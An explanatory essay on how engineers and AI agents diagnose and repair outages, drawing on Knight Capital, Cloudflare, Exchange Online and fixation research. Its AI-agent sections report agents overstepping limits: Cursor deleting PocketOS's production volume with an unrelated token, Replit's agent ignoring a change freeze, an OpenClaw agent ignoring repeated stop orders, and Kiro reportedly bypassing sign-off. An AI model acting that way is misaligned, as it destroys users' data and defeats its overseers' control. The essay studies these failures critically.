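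Accounts differ on whether Kiro evaded a control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off while fixing a bug. The Financial Times reported that the engineer's access removed the need for a second approval. The public evidence supports only the Financial Times's account, which is much less worrying because Kiro had no sign-off to evade.

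Deleting and rebuilding an environment resembles the re-imaging in Shani and Meek's data centre. It can work without a precise diagnosis because a fresh copy probably won't contain the fault, but it is slow, and everything that depends on the environment has to wait until the copy works. Suppose a successful rebuild would have saved an hour compared with asking an engineer. With a failure that takes 13 hours to put right, the action threshold is 13/14, or 93%.

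### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the one that customers rely on. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It found a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one program uses to reach another, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

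The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, have both confirmed that Railway restored the data. Cooper says this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Many readers of Crane's original post will have thought the data was permanently lost.

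The agent had very little to gain from acting quickly, because rental firms were working normally before the deletion and only a test task was stuck. If asking a developer would have delayed that task by ten minutes, B is 10. If C is 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, the threshold is 1,800/1,810, or 99.4%. Even this is too low, because the calculation gives a minute's delay to one test task the same weight as a minute in which every rental firm is missing its records. The agent could also have looked up which systems used the volume, a read-only check that would probably have taken seconds.

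### How sure, how reversible, and who could have stopped it

A repair can make things worse because whoever made it was too confident, because the action was hard to undo, or because no one was in a position to stop it. The cases differ in all three respects.

| Repair | How sure the actor was | Whether the action could be undone | Whether anyone could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's engineers uninstall the new code | Unknown, but sure enough to change seven servers | The code could be reinstalled, but Knight still bore the loss on the trades | Yes, staff had 45 minutes in which to disconnect SMARS |
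| Kiro reportedly deletes an environment | Unknown | Yes, but the interruption lasted 13 hours | Yes, a second reviewer could have refused, but the engineer's access required none |
| Cursor deletes PocketOS's volume | It later wrote that it had guessed | Yes, from backups that Crane didn't know about | Not once it had sent the command |

The evidence about confidence is the weakest, because nobody recorded a probability in any of the three cases. In the PocketOS case, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and its answer included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". But the language model composed that explanation after the deletion, in answer to an angry question, and it may not reflect what actually led to the command. A log of the checks the agent ran before the deletion would be better evidence. For the same reason, a team that wants to know whether its agent is well calibrated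 has to make it state a probability before each repair.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a volume deleted through the company's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately and also made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. If the delay had been there in April, the same wrong diagnosis and command would have led to a short outage. An agent therefore can't tell from an action's name alone whether it can be undone, and its owners shouldn't rely on an undo they haven't tried.

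In all three cases, the organisation had decided before anything went wrong who could intervene. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude, from 695 documented incidents involving AI agents and chatbots, that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model. They distinguish incidents that leave no time to intervene, such as the PocketOS deletion, from those in which someone intervenes and the agent carries on. In one of the latter, an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and didn't stop when its user repeatedly told it to.

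Written instructions have proved weak protection. Crane had given Cursor explicit safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion. In July 2025 another company's coding agent, Replit's, deleted a founder's production database although the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. Limits that the model cannot override are more reliable. Crane's agent found a token that he had created only to manage web addresses. He didn't know that it could also delete volumes, and he says that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating them didn't make that option obvious. On either account, a token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion, however sure the agent was.

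### How often repairs make incidents worse

These three cases became public because they went badly wrong. A correct server restart doesn't make the news, whether an agent or an engineer does it. The three failures could therefore have come from a hundred repairs or from ten million.

There seems to be no published count of mitigations that failed or made an incident worse, even in research on human responders. Sillito and Kutomi's thirty incidents include an outage in which someone accidentally deleted data, and another in which partial restarts failed before a full restart worked. Two in thirty isn't a reliable rate, because the engineers they interviewed tended to recall notable incidents and companies usually publish reports only on serious ones. Sillito and Kutomi also had to skim 584 public reports to find 15 usable ones, because most described the cause and the eventual fix but left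 out how responders had investigated. Such reports are likely to omit failed repairs too.

In two of their cases, responders made the opposite mistake to Knight's. They noticed a configuration change whose timing matched the trouble, but moved on when they couldn't see how it could be responsible. The change was at least partly to blame both times, and hours passed before anyone understood the connection. If Knight's example made engineers or agents slower to suspect recent changes, incidents like these would last longer.

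There are more figures for AI agents, but they measure how severe the failures were, not how often repairs fail. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies roughly 550 reported incidents involving coding agents. Nearly 60% caused damage in the top two of its severity levels, and the share was 65.1% among failures that occurred while the agent was fixing a bug. These figures can't show how often attempted bug fixes do serious damage, because the data exclude successful fixes and people rarely report trivial failures. They do suggest that when a repair fails badly enough for someone to report it, the harm is often large. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that their own counts describe the public record, not how common each kind of failure is.

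Researchers can avoid some of this selection by deliberately giving agents a false diagnosis. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. In one test, the agent can respond by restoring an outdated version of the software platform Node, which then affects every later build of the program. In another, an agent misled by notes into believing it caused a calendar conflict may delete a valid reminder and then announce a cancellation that never happened. The paper calls this second pattern cascading remediation, because the first wrong correction becomes the reason for further ones. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns of the same pattern in agents that respond to incidents.

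Well-documented examples from live outages are still scarce. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in March on a week with four serious incidents at Amazon's retail website and linked the trouble to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune (2026) adds that internal documents originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Neither side describes a repair that made an outage worse. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October that the final cut of a Swedish reality series had been lost, which is a destructive action by an agent but not clearly an attempted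 repair.

The list may be short partly because few organisations have let agents repair live systems on their own for long. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein expects the list to grow. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he compares putting an agent on call to automating a control system, and points out that the agent is itself an extremely complex piece of software.

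A team can gather its own statistics instead of waiting for public ones, by logging every repair its agent makes, whether the service recovered, and whether anything else broke. The log soon gives a useful rate of false remediation for common, mild repairs, but ruling out disasters takes much longer. After 100 repairs without a harmful one, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For the shop's rollback, that rate would hardly matter if the harm were another five minutes of outage. If the harm were a 30-hour loss of records, a 3% rate would mean an average loss of 54 minutes per repair, more than twice the 25 minutes that a correct rollback saves.

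## Holding on to a first hypothesis: Cloudflare, November 2025

Knight Capital's engineers did harm by acting on a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can also waste time, because people who believe it look for evidence and repairs in the wrong place. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Visitors to many of those sites got error pages for about three hours. For roughly the first two hours, Cloudflare's engineers suspected a large attack and a failing storage service, but neither was the cause.

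### An oversized file and a misleading coincidence

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day. The company scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring program reads a file of "features", the traits it should look at. Cloudflare generates a new version every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. The file normally lists about 60 features, and the program can handle at most 200.

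At 11:05 (all times UTC), engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. One query then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed the file past 200 features and crashed the scoring program. That program runs inside the core proxy, the software that customers' traffic passes through, so ordinary requests returned error pages. The failures began at 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times).

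The engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so at first only part of the database produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and it recovered or failed accordingly. An internal fault rarely behaves like that, and the engineers began to suspect an attack. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too. The company hosts that page entirely outside its network, so an internal fault should not have affected it. The failure was a coincidence, but some of the team took it as a sign of an attack on both systems. In the incident chat, engineers worried that this was another of the recent floods of junk traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

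The engineers' suspicion of an attack was reasonable. Suppose that they had put the probability of an attack at 20% before the status page failed, and that such a page has a 20% chance of failing during an attack and a 1% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the failure raises the probability of an attack to 83%. A coincidence can mislead even a careful reasoner, so the wrong belief alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. How the engineers treated later evidence matters more.

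| Hypothesis | When engineers held it | What they did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large attack | Early in the outage, with no exact times on record | Discussed it in the incident chat | Not on record |
| Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on, is failing and dragging them down | 11:32 to 13:05 | Adjusted traffic and limited accounts, then moved Workers KV onto an older version of the core proxy | Not on record, but errors fell after the move |
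| A bad feature file | Confident by 13:37 | Stopped new files and tested an old one by 14:24, then sent it to the whole network by 14:30 | Nothing, since the test confirmed it |

Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

The Workers KV hypothesis was partly right, which may be why it lasted an hour and a half. Workers KV was failing and causing failures in other products, but only because its own requests went through the broken proxy. Moving it to the older proxy at 13:05 reduced the harm. The move also narrowed the search, because the improvement suggested a fault in the usual proxy. Half an hour later the engineers were confident that the file was to blame. Cloudflare doesn't say that the move led them to this conclusion, but the order of events is consistent with it.

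Cloudflare's engineers could probably have found other evidence against an attack. The proxy was crashing with an error in its own code. Customers on the newest version of the proxy got error pages, while those on the older version got wrong bot scores but no error pages. The service could switch between working and failing only when a new file arrived, so plotting errors against the times of new files might have revealed the link. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, notes that the error codes pointed to servers failing to process requests, not to trouble reaching them. This is weaker evidence, since a flood of traffic can also make servers fail.

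### When a slow diagnosis is a fixation error

A fixation error is a failure to revise a first diagnosis despite new evidence against it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation error in 1990. Woods and several co-authors described them again in *Behind Human Error*, a book on why skilled people make mistakes in medicine, aviation and nuclear power.

In "this and nothing else", people stick to one explanation or plan and repeat the same action or recheck the same readings, often while noticing that nothing improves. In "everything but that", they jump between many hypotheses but never consider the correct one, so they look indecisive when they are stuck. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away signs that something is wrong. Knight's staff don't fit this last pattern because they left the 97 error e-mails unread, so they couldn't have explained them away.

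*Behind Human Error* also limits the term to cases where the behaviour persists over time and cues that could have prompted a revision were at least potentially available. The first diagnosis is usually a sensible reading of the early evidence. The book warns that hindsight makes it easy to decide which cue "should" have alerted people. It adds that experts are often right to ignore odd readings, since many turn out to be false alarms.

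Cloudflare's engineers held on to their early hypotheses, and cues to the right answer may have been available. But the post-mortem doesn't show that anyone saw evidence against the attack or the Workers KV hypothesis and discounted it, so the public record doesn't establish whether fixation contributed to the slow diagnosis. The incident more clearly fits what *Behind Human Error* calls a garden-path problem, in which strong early cues suggest a plausible but wrong answer and weaker, later cues suggest the right one. People who use a generally sound method will get such problems wrong, and so will an agent that learned the method from them.

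### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked breathing tube

To study fixation directly, a researcher needs many people facing the same problem with a known answer. *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) gave such a problem to 39 doctors in advanced anaesthesia training. In a realistic simulated operating room, each took over the care of a 29-year-old woman, represented by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because too little air was reaching her lungs. The cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, and no treatment for anything else gave lasting relief. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could also explain the problem at first sight, but there was evidence against each.

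Jenny Rudolph recorded what the doctors said and did, reviewed the videos with them, and sorted the doctors into four groups. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) gives the results, with averages for each group.

| Group | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
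| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The largest group of doctors failed even though they considered more possibilities than anyone else, which is the usual advice against fixation. Rudolph calls this "diagnostic vagabonding", moving from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any of them thoroughly. The successful doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses but tried more than twice as many steps for each. Rudolph concludes that the failures had more to do with how doctors monitored and corrected their own thinking than with gaps in technical knowledge.

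The comparison is partly circular, because Rudolph sorted the doctors by their actions. A doctor who happened to think of the blocked tube early would also have had more reason to keep going. The experiment shows that both kinds of failure are common among trained people under pressure, but it can't show that trying more steps would have helped the other thirty solve the problem.

### Why acting can correct a diagnosis

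*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) explains the results with a mathematical model, and the 2008 paper describes an earlier version in detail. The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis, with a plausibility between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. While working through the treatment steps for that diagnosis, the doctor interprets the evidence from each completed step, giving it less weight the more plausible the diagnosis already seems. Meanwhile, an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility. If it becomes more plausible than the leading one, the doctor switches to it and begins a new set of steps.

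In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. The outcome depends on how sharply the doctor reduces the weight given to evidence as a diagnosis becomes more plausible. If the reduction is steep, early confidence makes the doctor discount the evidence that would have lowered it, and the doctor never drops the first diagnosis. If the reduction is slight, the doctor drops the three wrong diagnoses quickly but then drops the right one too, because a rival becomes more plausible before the confirming evidence arrives. A moderate reduction keeps the doctor on each diagnosis long enough to test it fairly, so some confirmation bias helps.

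Speed of action matters for the same reason. When Morrison and colleagues shortened the time each step took for the doctor who jumped between diagnoses, the doctor began to settle on the right answer. A doctor who suspects a blocked tube can find out by trying to pass something down it, whereas watching the monitor for longer would not settle the question. The shop's one-server trial is the same kind of test.

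The researchers built the model to reproduce the four groups, so its success in doing so isn't independent support, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Two assumptions also limit what operations teams can take from it. In the main simulations, every action gives evidence that correctly supports or undermines the diagnosis, and a wrong action wastes only time. Neither assumption held at Knight, where removing the new code put seven more servers into the faulty state while the engineers were still looking for the cause. The case for learning by acting is therefore strongest for small, reversible steps.

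Morrison and colleagues also warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them jump between diagnoses instead. Telling an agent to "keep an open mind" carries the same risk.

### Do language models anchor?

Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early idea or suggestion. A language model could be prone to it because it works by continuing a text, and once that text contains a theory, everything the model writes afterwards builds on it.

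*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on computer failures. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults from two test systems made of many small services. A stronger model, GPT-5, then read 3,073 of the reasoning records and marked 16 kinds of mistake. Anchoring and failure to update a belief were among the four that best predicted a wrong answer. When either was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely.

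This is a correlation, and hard cases may produce both anchoring and wrong answers. The models were also much weaker than those running operations agents in late 2026. Anchoring was less common in the Qwen models, which reason at length before answering, than in Llama 3.2 and Command R+, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

Newer models still have a related weakness, premature closure, or settling on a conclusion before the evidence supports it. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on case files from real investigations. The main test used 64 cases about aircraft, ships, trains, chemical plants and vehicle defects. The model had to request evidence piece by piece, then either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but in 91% of its answers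 it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence supporting a conclusion and checked whether the model still reached one. Gemini was only 7 percentage points less likely to close the case than when they removed the same amount of other evidence. In two-thirds of these cases, the removed facts may have survived elsewhere in the file, so closing some of them was legitimate. But a 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on careful investigations became 26 points less likely to close the same kind of case, which suggests that Gemini relied too little on the evidence.

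The training had a side effect, as one would expect from Rudolph's results. The small model now left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed, down from 81% before training. A second round of training rewarded only the decision to close a case or leave it open. The model then closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the undetermined cases open, although its conclusions depended somewhat less on the evidence. Training can therefore reduce both errors together, but a team that measures only one may make the other worse.

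Experiments in medicine show similar failures. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to question a simulated patient and order tests. A classifier attributed 291 of their failures to premature closure and 348 to poor choice of hypotheses, but only 90 to inadequate investigations. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that held on to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of new information and never identified the patient's relapsed blood disorder. Neither result shows how often models anchor, since the first counts only failures and the second is a single case.

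### Hiding the reporter's theory

In an outage, the first theory often comes from a person. An engineer might write "checkout is down, probably the card processor" in the alert, and the agent would read both the symptom and the guess. In November 2026, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues tested a way of handling such guesses in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, using software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Their early single-agent system had tended to stick to whatever cause the person reporting the fault suggested.

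Their new system first rewrites the report to include only what the reporter observed. Ordinary software and a language model then turn gigabytes of recordings from the truck into a short timeline. Up to five separate sessions of the same language model analyze the timeline in parallel, each using a different method. For example, one builds a tree of possible causes and another traces the program code. Only one session is given the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence both for and against that theory. The system then merges the hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many sessions reached each one.

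The researchers tested the system and a single agent with the same model and tools on 12 past faults. The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

This is weak evidence that the more expensive system is better. The two had different results in only four cases. Only the system found the file in three of them, and only the single agent found it in the other. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. They also differed in budget, instructions and output format, and only six of the 12 reports contained a theory, so the system's two extra successes don't measure the benefit of hiding the theory. For the price of one run of the system, a team could run the single agent about nine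 times and pool the answers, which might work as well.

In one case, a truck that should have stopped at the edge of a ramp sometimes drove onto it. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the truck checked for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the excess speed had switched off this check. The single agent had to give three hypotheses, but all three treated the fault as a braking problem. In the larger system, an analyst that knew about the excess speed but not the reporter's theory found the real cause.

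In another case, only the analyst that saw the reporter's theory found an explanation that both human experts gave full marks, so discarding the theory would have lost that answer. Separating the theory from the observations and giving it to only one analyst worked in both cases, but the rewriting step has to keep the details needed for a diagnosis. Nobody could have solved the ramp case without the note about the excess speed.

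### Choosing a remedy, and what it costs in time

*Behind Human Error* reports that a person or team usually needs someone with a fresh point of view to break out of a fixation. It suggests bringing in a new person, having some members form their views separately, or appointing a devil's advocate. Human teams rarely have the time or staff for these during an outage, but an agent can start a fresh session in seconds and run several at once.

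Sessions of the same model are less independent than different people, though, because they share the same training. The same plausible but wrong explanation may mislead all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ranking by agreement also puts a correct answer low on the list when only one session finds it. In the ramp case, the right hypothesis came third because only one analyst had found it. A team that ran quick tests of the hypotheses in order would still have reached it, but an agent that acted only on the top one would not.

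Requiring a single agent to list alternatives takes little extra work, but the evidence that it helps is weak. As the ramp case shows, three hypotheses can all be versions of one idea. Riddell and colleagues also required three hypotheses from every model. On the easier of their two test systems, the best model's first hypothesis was fully correct 31% of the time, and at least one of its three was correct 36% of the time. That is a gain of 5 percentage points from the two extra hypotheses, compared with 4 from random guesses. The researchers noticed that models often filled the list with weak second and third answers.

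Requiring a search for evidence against the favoured hypothesis looks more promising, though only one case supports this. The Volvo analyst assigned to a wrong theory about a truck's unloading site found the real defect while trying to disprove that theory. Writing down in advance what a repair should do serves a similar purpose.

In a serious outage, the time that extra analysis takes matters more than the money. At PagerDuty's $5,000 a minute, the extra $7.75 for the larger Volvo system equals the loss from about a tenth of a second of downtime. How long the agent should wait for extra analysis depends on the repair. In the Volvo test, the larger system's first hypothesis was correct about the file in 8 of 12 cases, against 6 for the single agent. Suppose extra analysts improved the shop agent's diagnosis by the same amount, from 50% to 67%. A right rollback saves 25 minutes and a wrong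 one wastes 5, so the improvement would save 5 minutes on average, one-sixth of the 30-minute difference. If the analysts need longer than that, the agent should roll back without them. Emptying the order queue requires 91% confidence, so extra analysis would help there only if it raised confidence far above 67% or turned up a better repair.

The agent can also run the one-server trial while the other sessions work, and then give all of them the result.

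A human can also provide the fresh view if the agent's page opens with the timeline rather than the agent's conclusion. An engineer who reads the conclusion first starts with the agent's theory, much as the Volvo agent started with the reporter's. In the Volvo study, both experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in 8 of the 12 cases. In two of those eight, neither expert accepted any of the system's hypotheses.

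A sensible time to start a fresh session is after a repair fails, because the failure is evidence against the diagnosis that prompted it. Cloudflare's engineers tried to restore Workers KV by adjusting traffic and limiting accounts, but the outage continued. A new session at that point should get the telemetry and the list of failed repairs, but not the theory that led to them. Waiting until a repair fails means the new session would not delay recovery when the first repair works, and even a ten-minute second look would be short compared with a three-hour outage.

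## Restoring service before the cause is known: Exchange Online, November 2026

Cloudflare's engineers moved one service onto an older proxy, which reduced the harm from their outage half an hour before they were confident of its cause. Many reliability engineers recommend restoring service first and looking for the root cause afterwards. Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is a hard test of that rule. Most users of Exchange Online, the email and calendar service that Microsoft sells to organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. Restarting servers didn't restore service, and the usual rollback tools didn't help. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the preliminary Microsoft report discussed in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

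### The case for mitigating first

Sachto and Walcer (2022), in *Anatomy of an Incident*, urge responders to "stop the bleeding" and begin their chapter on recovery with urgent mitigations. Mace (2020) makes a fuller argument in *Generic mitigations*, an essay O'Reilly and Google produced together. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage and that responders can take without fully understanding the one they face.

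The most common mitigation is a rollback. Responders can also drain traffic (send it from a failing site to a healthy one), add capacity, or block a user or query that is causing trouble. They can degrade the service so that it does less work per request; the shop, for example, might stop showing product recommendations. Restarting isn't on Mace's list, but most operators would include it, and Lightrun, which sells an AI operations agent, lists it in its documentation as a temporary option.

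Mace argues that teams can shorten an outage more easily by speeding up mitigation than by speeding up diagnosis. Users suffer until somebody mitigates the outage. Diagnosis is hard to speed up because engineers would have prevented most of the faults that are easy to find, but they can build and practise mitigations months ahead. Mace therefore wants teams to judge themselves by their time to mitigation, and to build tools so safe that anyone on call will use them on the slightest suspicion that they might help, which would put the action threshold for those tools close to zero.

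Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends that, before any risky change, engineers prepare a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverses whatever triggered a problem. One Google engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread from it.

Like restarts, some other mitigations destroy evidence, so responders should save some of it before they act. *Debug production safely*, a lesson for software developers, points out that a rollback removes the failing code and that emptying a queue deletes messages that might have explained the failure. A companion lesson, *Recover and prevent*, allows two minutes for saving the list of running processes, memory use, open network connections and the last 20 minutes of logs. An agent could do this in seconds if someone has already written the script.

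### The case for diagnosing first

The argument against restoring service before the cause is known is that a mitigation is also a change, and responders make it when they understand the system least. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists mitigating operational problems among the risks that will contribute to incidents for as long as there is software. For example, restarting every program at once can make them all reconnect at the same moment and overwhelm a healthy database.

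Even a rollback that works can do harm. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Design for Recovery*, from a book on secure and reliable systems, warns that returning to an older release may bring back its security holes. On 17 November 2026, a patch for flaws in the programming language PHP slowed the US National Security Agency's internal network, according to reports collected in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). Rolling back the patch might restore the network's speed, but it would also reopen the flaws. An agent looking only at response times wouldn't know what the patch was for, so it couldn't judge whether to make that trade.

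A successful mitigation can also end the search for the cause too early. Once users stop complaining, the investigation loses its urgency, and a feature that someone intended to switch off temporarily may stay off for a year.

Mace accepts part of this case. If a new release is causing errors and the team drains the first site to receive it, the same errors will appear half an hour later when the next site gets the release. Responders therefore have to diagnose enough to know what kind of failure they have. Both sides agree that some diagnosis is needed before acting. They disagree about how much, and the right amount depends on the mitigation.

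Engineers can sometimes restore service without knowing exactly what went wrong. On 8 April 2026, customers had trouble reaching several services in Microsoft 365, the family of office products that includes Exchange Online, after an outside network provider changed its configuration. Microsoft (2026) identified the problem and sent the traffic over other routes, and the outage was over in 27 minutes. Its engineers had to know where the fault lay, but not what was wrong with the provider's settings, which they couldn't have corrected anyway.

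### How Exchange Online failed

Connections to Exchange Online pass through a layer of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix on them that contained a hidden defect, which made servers freeze under heavy load. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, blamed lock contention (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time, and contention occurs when many parts wait for the same lock. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested on less powerful ones (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

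The gateways were then short of capacity and carrying extra traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) while North American demand was at its daily peak. Servers began to freeze. Software automatically moved their traffic to the servers that still worked, which froze as well. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

The times below come from three accounts. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) draws on the preliminary report, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) follows the final report. Rijo's *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail* (2026) uses measurements from outside Microsoft.

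| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves onto the gateways, a routine automatic step |
| 16:20 | The outage begins |
| About 17:35 | Traffic to Exchange Online falls to about 85% below its expected level |
| 17:54 | Microsoft announces that it is investigating a problem in the Americas |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin returning the gateway code to its earlier state |
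| About 11:20 | Traffic starts to recover |
| 14:17 | Outlook on the web works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Fifteen hours passed before engineers began the repair that worked, and the repair then took almost nine more.

A complete diagnosis would have taken far longer than that. Nearly 14% of total capacity was missing, which Office Watch, following the preliminary report of 15 November, attributes to an unrelated fault the day before. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version of 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. If Microsoft was still revising its account of the causes a week later, waiting for a full explanation was not a realistic option.

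### What the engineers tried

Restarting a frozen server is quick and clears whatever the program was stuck on, but it didn't remove the defect in Microsoft's servers or the load that triggered it. When engineers restarted the servers, they came back, and the waiting traffic immediately swamped each one. Phones and computers that couldn't reach their mailboxes kept trying, and Rijo reports that they opened as many as 70% more connections than normal. If a fifth of the servers are working and demand is 1.7 times its usual level, each working server faces about eight and a half times its normal number of connections.

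The retries also help explain why the outage outlasted the conditions that started it. After North America's working day ended, traffic to Exchange Online stayed about 85% below what the network monitoring company Kentik would have expected at each hour. In a failure like this, responders can't rely on the system to recover by itself once demand falls.

Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help, because such tools are generally built to reverse the latest release and the change that introduced the defect was months old. Looking at the most recent changes would also have missed the defect, but it would have pointed to the loss of capacity and the arrival of the Teams traffic, which both helped to set off the failure. Moving the Teams traffic elsewhere is a sensible early step in such a case because it reduces the load. But it leaves the defect in place, and once most of the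 servers had frozen, the retries alone might have overwhelmed the rest.

The repair began at 07:20. Engineers reverted the gateway code to its state before the July fix and returned servers to service in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. This targeted rollback depended on a diagnosis in a way an ordinary one doesn't, because somebody first had to work out which of several months of changes to remove.

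The batches required much less knowledge, because the engineers only had to notice that restarted servers failed as soon as traffic reached them. The same code had coped with ordinary traffic for more than three months, so a large group of servers restarted together, with most connections held back at first, might have stayed up even with the defect. That could have restored part of the service hours earlier, but this is uncertain because Microsoft made both changes together and their effects are hard to separate. Holding connections back also requires a way to turn them away before they reach the gateways. Mace warns strongly against inventing a new way to degrade a service during an outage, so a team that didn't have such a mechanism by 16:20 would have been unwise to improvise one.

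One mitigation worked without any diagnosis. Microsoft extended the time limit for delivering email to 48 hours, so that delayed messages would wait instead of bouncing back to their senders and possibly being lost. This didn't restore anyone's mailbox, but it was the right step whether the cause was a Windows defect, a broken cable or an attack. At the start of an outage, an agent should look for actions like this, which limit permanent damage under every hypothesis it is considering.

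### The diagnosis hidden in each mitigation

The failures all occurred because each generic mitigation works only if certain things are true of the fault. Choosing one therefore amounts to making a diagnosis, even if nobody states it.

| Mitigation | What it assumes | A quick check | Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A recent change is at fault, and the older version still works | Compare the start of the trouble with the list of changes | The faulty change was from July |
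| Restart | The fault clears on restart and won't return at once | Restart one server and watch it under real traffic | The servers came back, but traffic swamped them |
| Drain | The fault is local, and other sites have room | Compare errors and spare capacity at each site | Every site had the defect, so moving traffic spread the freezing |
| Add capacity | The service is short of machines, and new ones won't share the fault | Add one machine and watch it | Newer machines froze more readily |

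Adding capacity is the easiest of these to get wrong. The most modern servers, with the most cores, would have been the most likely to freeze. But the gateways were short of capacity, so an engineer or agent who saw overloaded servers would reasonably want to add more.

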